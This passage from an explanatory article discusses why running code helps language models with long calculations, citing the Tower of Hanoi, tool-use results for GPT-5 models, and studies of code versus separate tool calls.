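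The Tower of Hanoi shows why execution helps with long calculations. Solving it with eight discs takes 255 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete the sequence without error only 77 per cent of the time, while a program of a few lines can generate every move. The rules are the same for any number of discs, so translating the problem into a program gets no harder as the calculation grows.

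With tools, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano all scored between 81 and 84 per cent overall. Without them, Srivastava and colleagues report declines of 16.81, 15.86 and 43.95 per cent respectively. The abstract leaves unclear whether these are percentage points or shares of the original score, so GPT-5's score without tools could be about 67 or 70 per cent, a large drop either way. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model, lost the most, although it nearly matched the others with tools. One would expect this if the three models translate problems into programs about equally well but the smallest calculates much worse.

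Tong and colleagues also found that the gap between prose and execution widened as problems grew, for example when numbers had more digits or tables had more cells. Their main test left out the strongest reasoning models, but they report that the results generally held in a smaller test that included some of them. These problems all have exact answers and clearly stated rules, so they are easier to translate into programs than a firm's loosely worded request.

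For some tasks, the main benefit of code may be fewer steps, which could justify using it even when it doesn't produce more right answers. *E-Bench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on product tasks that require many calls to software tools. It found that one block of code could replace a long sequence of separate calls without lowering accuracy.
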